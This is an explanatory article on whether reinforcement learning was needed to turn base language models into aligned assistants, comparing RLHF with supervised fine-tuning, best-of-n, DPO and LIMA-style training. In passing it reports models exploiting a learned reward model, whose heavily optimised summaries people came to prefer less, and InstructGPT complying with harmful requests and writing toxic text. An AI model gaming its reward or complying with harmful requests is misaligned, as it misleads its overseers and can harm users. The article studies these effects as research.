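# Was reinforcement learning necessary to make language models into aligned assistants?

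## What would it mean for reinforcement learning to have been necessary?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web, which produces a base model. Much shorter training then turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. In 2022, the companies behind these assistants, OpenAI and Anthropic, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this later training. In RLHF, people compare responses, developers train a second model to predict their judgments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. RLHF became the standard method, but researchers have since come close to its results without reinforcement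 learning, which raises the question of whether the laboratories ever needed it.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, and a text containing a question can continue with something other than an answer. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, might well respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases of the same kind. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished predicting the next word from carrying out the task a user has in mind.

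Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's first general RLHF assistant, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The paper gives more examples, with prompts that the researchers picked to make the point. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked it the purpose of a list in a short program, it gave four multiple-choice options without choosing one, though it did answer that question in about half of its attempts.

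Later and larger base models behave similarly. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then produces a string of stray calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained as an assistant, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

In these cases the model already has the knowledge but lacks the habit of answering. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining. Assistant alignment, the goal here, means making a model that follows instructions helpfully, honestly and without doing harm, which is much narrower than aligning AI in general.

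### The recipe of 2022

OpenAI had already tried the procedure on a smaller problem, training models to summarise Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). InstructGPT extended it to the requests customers typed into OpenAI's interface.

It begins with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write model responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, appears in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) as

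$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{*})\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^{*}$ is the example response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole example response after that prompt. Lowering the loss raises that probability. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this is the pretraining loss applied to different text.

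Stiennon and colleagues objected to supervised fine-tuning for three reasons. Its loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. And a model trained only to continue text written by people can perform worse when it has to continue its own.

Next come comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses each, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To turn these verdicts into scores, the recipe assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

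$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$; $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of response $y$ to prompt $x$; $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores; and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response scores a point higher than another, the judge should prefer it about 73 percent of the time; if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

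The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Its training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. This is ordinary classification, and no step so far has used reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning enters last. The SFT model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, receives one of about 31,000 further prompts, writes a response and gets a score from the reward model. Training seeks the parameters that maximise

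$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of responses $y$ sampled from the policy itself, with $\mathcal{D}$ now denoting the set of prompts. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each response's score, so a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses about $2.3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward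 model was trained on.

Why not maximise this directly, as one minimises the SFT loss? Because a random choice of discrete tokens stands between the parameters and the score, and, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the objective is therefore not differentiable. Reinforcement learning gets around the obstacle with a policy gradient. Leaving the KL penalty aside, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

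where $J$ is the average reward and $\nabla_\theta$ the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. In words: sample a response, then make it more probable in proportion to its reward. An SFT update has the same form, with the example $y^{*}$ in place of the sample and a constant weight of one. The two methods differ in who wrote the response and in how much it counts. A response with a negative weight becomes less probable, and SFT has no counterpart to that.

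InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refined policy-gradient algorithm. PPO limits how much a batch of responses can change the policy. It also adds a value function, a network that estimates the coming reward while a response is still incomplete. Training therefore requires running four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The reinforcement learning problem itself is about as simple as such problems get, because each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score.

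### Five ingredients

The recipe has five removable parts: demonstrations, comparisons, a separate reward model, sampling from the current policy, and the policy-gradient update. (OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage to recover performance lost on academic benchmarks, but this barely changed the labelers' preferences.) The rival methods use different subsets of these parts.

Best-of-n, or rejection sampling, means drawing *n* responses to a prompt and keeping the one that a reward model or a person scores highest. A developer can do this for each user request, or can collect the winning responses and run SFT on them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons with a classification loss, without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a repeated cycle in which the current policy writes several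 responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy on a new pair made of the best and worst responses.

| Method | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Separate reward model | Samples from current policy | Policy-gradient update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Best-of-n, then SFT | usually | yes, or ratings | yes, or a human rater | once per round | no |
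| DPO | usually | yes | no | no | no |
| Online DPO | usually | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PPO, as in InstructGPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Usually" is there because most methods start from an SFT model, though they don't have to. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they made a substitute by training a model on the preferred response in each pair.

The most common comparison in the literature, DPO against PPO, changes three ingredients at once, so any of them could cause a gap between the two. Comparing online DPO with PPO is a cleaner test of the policy gradient. The table also doesn't show how each method treats bad responses. SFT on best-of-n winners discards the losing responses, while PPO and both kinds of DPO can make them less likely.

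"Current" is also a matter of degree. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it by *s*, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Training is fully online at *s* = 1 and offline if that model is never refreshed. Fresh responses also don't necessarily come with new human judgments. *D2PO* (2024) points out that online methods usually keep relying on preferences from a fixed, older set of responses, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons did come from its SFT models.

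### What people mean by RLHF

In the narrow sense, RLHF is training against a reward model with PPO or a similar algorithm. In the broad sense, it is any training guided by human ratings. The distinction mattered as early as the announcement of InstructGPT, where OpenAI called RLHF its core technique but noted that the models customers could use came from a "similar but slightly different" method. Commenters on Paul Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* used OpenAI's index of its models to explain the difference. Apparently, text-davinci-002 was trained by SFT on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained by PPO against a reward model. One commenter complained that "RLHF" was becoming confusing because some people would apply it to both models and others only to the second.

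There is no sharp line between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the special case of reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of +1 and the data do not depend on the model. Training a model on its own responses, with the bad ones filtered out, is already partway to reinforcement learning.

What counts as evidence depends on which sense of RLHF is meant. The broad sense includes DPO, so DPO's success is a success for RLHF. In the narrow sense, DPO is a rival, and its success is evidence against the need for reinforcement learning. Some of the disagreement in the field comes from using the term in these different senses. Christiano wrote in 2023 that imitation learning "works nearly as well" as RLHF. Lambert holds that the field has learned repeatedly that it cannot easily do without "RLHF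 and related methods", which include DPO. Both could be right about PPO, but they disagree about whether comparisons add much to good demonstrations. Here, "RLHF" without qualification has the narrow sense of training a policy on its own sampled responses to raise their reward-model score.

### Necessary for what?

The weakest claim is that nobody could have built a usable assistant without reinforcement learning. A single counterexample refutes it, and OpenAI had one before it published the InstructGPT method. The customer prompts in InstructGPT's training data came from people using an earlier version, deployed in January 2021, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone. People can still argue about how good an assistant has to be to count as usable, but I don't think they can argue about whether one could be built without reinforcement learning.

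A more interesting claim is that, in 2022, reinforcement learning was necessary to reach the same quality with the same amount of computing and human labor. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), the PPO version 60, and the pretraining of GPT-3 3,640. PPO therefore used about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but still under 2 percent of what pretraining used. People's time may matter more. Rafailov and colleagues accept RLHF's premise that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Commenters on Christiano's essay disagreed about this. Some thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect for ChatGPT, while others replied that good dialogues would have been far more laborious to produce and harder to control.

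Whether reinforcement learning was necessary also depends on the date. In 2022, OpenAI could have collected more demonstrations or used best-of-n followed by SFT, but DPO did not appear until 2023, and nobody can imitate an aligned assistant until someone has made one. A later method that equals PPO shows that the policy gradient was dispensable in principle, but not that a laboratory in 2022 had an equally good option available.

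Finally, reinforcement learning might be necessary for safe behaviour that generalises to new situations. InstructGPT is a poor test of this, because its labelers prioritised helpfulness during training and the model generally complied with harmful requests. When told to write toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Some of what it learned did generalise, since it followed instructions in French and about code, both of which were rare in its training data. Lambert argues that RLHF generalises far better than SFT because it judges whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. But DPO does both without a policy gradient, so his argument supports training on comparisons more than it supports reinforcement learning. A reward model is also reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, which is partly why RLHF uses a KL penalty. Testing the claim requires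 prompts unlike those in training, because an SFT model could match an RLHF model's preference scores on everyday requests and still comply with a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

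## What did the experiments up to 2022 show?

By the end of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all published experiments in training language models on human comparisons of outputs. The resulting models usually beat models trained only on demonstrations. But few of the experiments used the comparisons for anything other than reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence that comparisons help than that PPO does.

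### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained SFT models on about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired labelers and used PPO to train policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller PPO model's summary to the Reddit user's own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an SFT model ten times its size.

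Part of this advantage came from the length of the summaries. The PPO models tended to write close to the limit of 48 tokens, and a longer summary covers more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, preference for the PPO models fell by about five points. Length explained about a third of the gap between the PPO and SFT models with 6.7 billion parameters.

A bigger problem is that the SFT models imitated summaries by Reddit users, who wrote them for their own purposes, whereas the labelers had detailed instructions, training and regular feedback from the researchers. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave the top mark to 23 percent of the users' summaries, 20 percent of the larger SFT model's and 45 percent of the larger PPO model's. The SFT model had nearly matched its examples, so better examples might have improved it. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a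 fair test would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, but they judged this too expensive, having already used thousands of hours on comparisons.

They did try another use of the reward model, which was best-of-n with summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality, but PPO had moved the model further from its starting point. For best-of-n, this distance has a simple formula:

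$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance is about 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.2 for 512. The final PPO policies had distances of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

The KL penalty limits this distance, and an experiment with an earlier reward model shows why. Light PPO training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

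So for summaries, most of the gain seems to have come from having a reward model, and PPO was one way to use it. PPO's practical advantage is that it uses most of its compute in training, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model, while best-of-64 requires writing 64 summaries every time a user wants one.

### Answers from the web

A year later, OpenAI compared the two methods on a harder task. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web through text commands and answer questions with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors provided the demonstrations for SFT by answering about 6,000 questions using the same browser. They also judged about 21,500 pairs of model answers.

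Best-of-n improved on the plain SFT model more than PPO did, although both used the same reward model. Judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's 68 percent of the time, but preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's only 58 percent of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-n brought little further benefit, and Nakano and colleagues left PPO out of their main systems.

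This doesn't make best-of-n the better training method, because it used far more computation per answer, and 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one. Nakano and colleagues also pointed out that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from SFT and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. They still saw some benefit from reinforcement learning when little computation was available for each answer.

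The researchers closed much of the gap they had first seen between SFT and PPO by tuning the SFT model's sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token) and its number of passes through the data. Comparing a carefully tuned PPO model with a poorly tuned SFT model would therefore have overstated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Judges also preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to those of the contractors whose demonstrations it had learned from, 56 percent of the time. The contractors had worked to much the same criteria as the judges, so the objection to the Reddit demonstrations doesn't apply here. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they wouldn't expect a system that only imitated people to win more than half the time, though they allowed that it might by making fewer random mistakes than those people.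 The result is good evidence that training on comparisons helps, but the system used no reinforcement learning.

### Assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic began with prompting, an even simpler method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. The prompt improved the models' choices on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with little or no loss of other abilities in the large models. The models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

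A long prompt takes up space in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues also trained its effect into the model, which they called context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ the text that follows, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[P(X\mid C)\,\|\,P_\theta(X)\big]$$

where $P(X\mid C)$ comes from the original model with the prompt and $P_\theta(X)$ from the new model without it. The new model learns to behave as if the prompt were there.

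The same paper compared preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models, with imitation learning. Preference models did much better when responses varied in quality by degree, as summaries do. There was little difference when responses could only be right or wrong, such as programs that either pass their tests or fail. But these experiments only measured how well a model recognises a better response. At that point, Askell and colleagues were predicting that reinforcement learning would turn better recognition into better writing.

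Anthropic tested the prediction the following year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to models and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so that the preference model could learn what to avoid. Training started from a context-distilled model, with no SFT stage.

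Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model. They also preferred the best RLHF model to professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though Bai and colleagues advised caution about that figure because the test was not adversarial and might not reflect real tasks. These results show that a laboratory could do without the usual set of demonstrations, apart from the 14 conversations in the prompt. But the context-distilled model had learned nothing from the crowdworkers' choices, and Bai and colleagues described context distillation as much like simple prompting. The gap between the models therefore reflects the effects of the human data and the algorithm together, so it doesn't show that Anthropic needed reinforcement learning.

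In the same paper, models that Anthropic trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those it trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the comparisons in the training data. Anthropic also improved its models significantly by retraining them about once a week and using the new ones to collect fresh comparisons from crowdworkers. A controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported this finding.

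DeepMind's Sparrow provides stronger evidence for reinforcement learning. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters both chose between responses and judged whether a response broke specific rules, such as bans on threats and financial advice. People preferred the RLHF model to baselines that used only prompting, only SFT or only reranking (best-of-n). People who deliberately tried to make the RLHF model break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations, and they succeeded much more often with the baselines. Best-of-n had beaten PPO in the web-search experiment, so which method works better seems to depend on the task and the set-up.

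Google's LaMDA, another dialogue model from 2022, used SFT and ranking with no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues noted that LaMDA's raters rated each response on its own instead of comparing two. LaMDA shows that a large laboratory could choose a method without reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which method was better.

### What InstructGPT's numbers measure

The most influential experiment was InstructGPT, which people often cite for outperforming GPT-3. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

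These figures measure the effect of the whole training process, including the demonstrations. The more relevant figure is InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4 percent, plus or minus two points, against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues define as their baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 73 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about one point of reward, while PPO's 58 percent in the web-search experiment corresponds to about a third of a point.

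Subtracting one win rate from another can't show PPO's share of the improvement, because the rates come from separate comparisons and aren't on a single scale. Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model above GPT-3 with worked examples, yet InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat that version of GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues tuned the SFT baseline by searching over learning rates and training lengths, and chose the final model by its reward-model score. They trained it for 16 passes through the data because longer training improved human ratings, even though its loss on unseen demonstrations began to worsen after one pass. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to the original group. I therefore think the 73 percent reflects a real difference between the two models.

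It is harder to say what caused the difference, because the stages used different kinds of prompts:

| Training stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

The test prompts all came from customers. PPO training used the same kind of prompt, while about 89 percent of the SFT prompts came from labelers. The SFT prompts were also less varied than one would expect from their number, because OpenAI made several training examples from the same instruction by changing its worked examples.

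The demonstrations were also short, which may have taught the SFT model to say too little. Answers to labeler-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, while answers to customer prompts averaged 88. In a separate test on toxic text, labelers liked the SFT model's continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was giving "very short or degenerate responses". More demonstrations on customer prompts might have fixed some of this without reinforcement learning.

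The paper also shows how much the data can matter when the algorithm stays the same. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and the T0 model 79 percent. Ouyang and colleagues blamed the mix of tasks. Academic datasets favour questions whose answers are easy to mark, such as classification, while 57 percent of customer requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

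Computation was not a major obstacle to using PPO, which needed less than 2 percent as much as pretraining. That figure includes processing the pretraining text mixed into PPO, at eight examples for every response the policy wrote, so PPO without this text would have needed even less. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

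Ouyang and colleagues suggest other algorithms, none of which they tested, that might have produced "even better results" from the same data. One is expert iteration, which repeatedly samples responses and trains the model to imitate the better ones. Another is SFT on a subset of the comparison data. A third is maximising reward while limiting the number of harmful responses.

SFT on the comparison data would have been especially easy to try. Labelers had already ranked several responses to every reward-model prompt, and most of those prompts came from customers. Keeping the top response to each prompt would have given OpenAI more than twice as many examples as its SFT dataset had, with no further labeling. Some top responses would have been poor, because sometimes every response to a prompt is weak, but OpenAI could have filtered those out using the labelers' quality ratings.

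### The model that many mistook for RLHF

OpenAI sold a model, text-davinci-002, that it had trained in much this way. The method, which OpenAI called FeedME, was SFT on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. After the InstructGPT announcement of January 2022, many people assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, and some researchers blamed RLHF for the lack of variety in its answers. They learned otherwise late that year from OpenAI's index of its models. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO, on 28 November 2022.

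Some readers accused OpenAI of misleading them, while others replied that the announcement had mentioned a different training method. People who used the model for months saw nothing in its behaviour to make them doubt the label. This evidence is informal, since few of them had an RLHF model of the same generation to compare it with, but it does show that SFT with human filtering was good enough for a commercial assistant.

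*How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two models directly. It was published by Scale, a company that supplied human feedback to OpenAI and so had a stake in the result. The models sorted 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt included four examples, the older model got 91.6 percent right and the PPO model 87.2 percent, a difference of only 11 reviews. Without examples, the PPO model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older model's. The PPO model was also much better at rhyme and poetic metre.

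Scale also found that the PPO model wrote about 65 percent more text in a test on 60 Wikipedia introductions. When the prompt asked for a one-sentence summary, its summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. The extra text often contained useful information, but length had inflated PPO's advantage in the Reddit experiment, and a judge who likes detail may favor longer summaries here too.

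Even an independent comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 couldn't isolate the effect of PPO. Both models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, but text-davinci-003 came later and may have had newer or better human data, so the comparison could overstate PPO's effect. It could also understate the effect if text-davinci-002 had learned indirectly from reinforcement learning. Leike said that the highly rated responses used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models, and some of those models may have been trained with PPO. Comparing the two can show which was better at a given task, but not how good a purely supervised model would have been.

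### The missing control

Two further experiments would have helped a laboratory choose a training method. One was to spend the whole labeling budget on demonstrations and train with SFT, which would have tested whether comparisons were worth their cost. Neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues ran this experiment.

The web-search experiment allows a rough estimate, because Nakano and colleagues reported how long the work took: about 15 minutes for a demonstration and 10 for a comparison. The 16,000 comparisons that trained the reward model would have taken nearly 2,700 hours. In that time, the contractors could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, for a total of 16,900 instead of 6,200. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the model's reward score by about 0.13. If that trend had continued, the gain would have been

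$$0.13\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{16{,}900}{6{,}200}\right)\approx 0.19, \qquad \sigma(0.19)\approx 0.55$$

So judges would have preferred the SFT model with more data to the original about 55 percent of the time, close to PPO's 58 percent and well below best-of-64's 68 percent. By this estimate, PPO would have beaten SFT with equal labor only about 53 percent of the time.

The estimate extrapolates beyond its data and relies on a reward model's scores instead of human judgments. Web research is also an unusual task, because comparisons were slow when judges had to check each answer against its references. In ordinary conversation, choosing between two responses may take much less time than writing a good one, which would favour comparisons. Still, PPO's advantage over SFT in this experiment was small enough that the way people's time was split between writing answers and comparing them could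 have accounted for most of it.

The other experiment is to keep the comparisons and the reward model but replace PPO with SFT on the highest-scoring samples. A fair test would use the same prompts and a similar amount of computation for both methods. OpenAI already had what it needed to train the web-search model on its own best-of-64 answers and measure how much of the 68 percent win rate remained when the model wrote only one answer. For InstructGPT, it could have sampled several responses to each of the 31,000 customer prompts, trained on the ones the reward model scored highest, and compared the result with PPO. Both models would then have been trained on customer requests, and any remaining gap would have been much better evidence for reinforcement learning than the 73 percent result against SFT on demonstrations.

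## Can about a thousand good examples make an assistant?

InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations were mostly short. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, fine-tuned a base model on exactly 1,000 long, carefully chosen examples. They used no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning, yet people often liked the model's answers at least as much as those of commercial assistants.

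Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, a base model could continue a question in many ways, and assistant training makes it stick to the helpful reply. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough, which they could test.

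### How LIMA was made

The base model was LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters. The examples came from six sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
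| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on the answers. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions and the top answer to each, if it scored at least 10. They threw out answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. They kept to one tone in their own 200 answers and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

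LIMA trained on fewer examples than InstructGPT, but it probably had at least as much text to imitate. Its thousand responses averaged about 685 tokens, or roughly 685,000 in total, while InstructGPT's demonstrations came to about 555,000, estimated from their average lengths. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model trained with PPO. Zhou and colleagues also marked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that 44 did what the prompt asked and 25 were excellent.

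Zhou and colleagues then tested which properties of the data mattered by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and having ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. They credited the variety of the Stack Exchange prompts, though they acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the filters for quality and style lowered the grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve it.

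The last result is weaker than it looks because the grading instructions reserved the top mark for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Scores on such a scale can stop rising once a model has learned the format, even if the content of its answers could still improve.

Small additions to the data could have large effects. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. Six examples with unusual formats, such as a product page with set headings, greatly improved its answers to other requests for a particular structure. The model wrote a marketing plan with the requested sections, although none of its training examples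 was a marketing plan.

### Did LIMA show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results demonstrated the importance of pretraining relative to "large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning approaches". One problem is that their headline figures count ties in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique posted on a forum in 2023, separates the results:

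| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Opponent better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

GPT-4 therefore won about three times as often as LIMA. LIMA won about 132 comparisons against text-davinci-003 and lost about 105. If the judges had no real preference between the two, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in twelve.

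The base models also differed. GPT-4 may have won because of its pretraining, and LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 because of its own. A fair test would have trained LLaMA 65B with PPO and compared the result with LIMA. Alpaca 65B was the only opponent built on the same base model, but it too was trained with SFT, on 52,000 examples distilled from another model. LIMA's win over Alpaca is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

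The test prompts may have favoured LIMA too. One group of researchers wrote prompts for training and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that earlier contact between the groups had led to "certain shared priors". Of the 50 test prompts they analysed, 43 had a training example in a related format. InstructGPT's PPO model had a similar advantage over its SFT baseline.

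Finally, LIMA did learn from human preferences. Readers' votes on competing Stack Exchange answers are a form of preference data. Zhou and colleagues trained on the top-voted answers, which is best-of-n followed by SFT, with people writing the samples and readers judging them. They also chose the WritingPrompts stories by hand from among the most upvoted posts, so votes helped select 550 of the 1,000 examples. The researchers used their own preferences too when they picked the final version of the model by looking at its answers to 50 further prompts.

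LIMA is still strong evidence that a laboratory could make a competitive assistant without a reward model or a policy gradient. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have done in 2022, because it was built on LLaMA 65B, which came out in 2023. Nobody knows whether the same 1,000 examples would have worked as well on GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues also said that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

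### An assistant without any training

If alignment teaches a model so little, a prompt might be able to replace it. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much alignment training had changed a model's choice of words. They took answers by Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. At each point in an answer, they gave its base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

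The token the assistant chose was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The other tokens were mostly words that set the style or introduced a refusal, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues found similarly small changes in two assistants trained only with SFT, so by this measure RLHF did not change the model noticeably more than SFT did.

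But the measure makes prediction much easier for the base model by giving it the chat model's words up to that point. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, for example, the rest is easy to predict. The measure also counts every token equally, although a single token can make an answer wrong, as an example in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) shows. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the chat model correctly added 204, 160 and 330 to get 694. A base model that had learned only the chat model's style set out the same sum but got 894.

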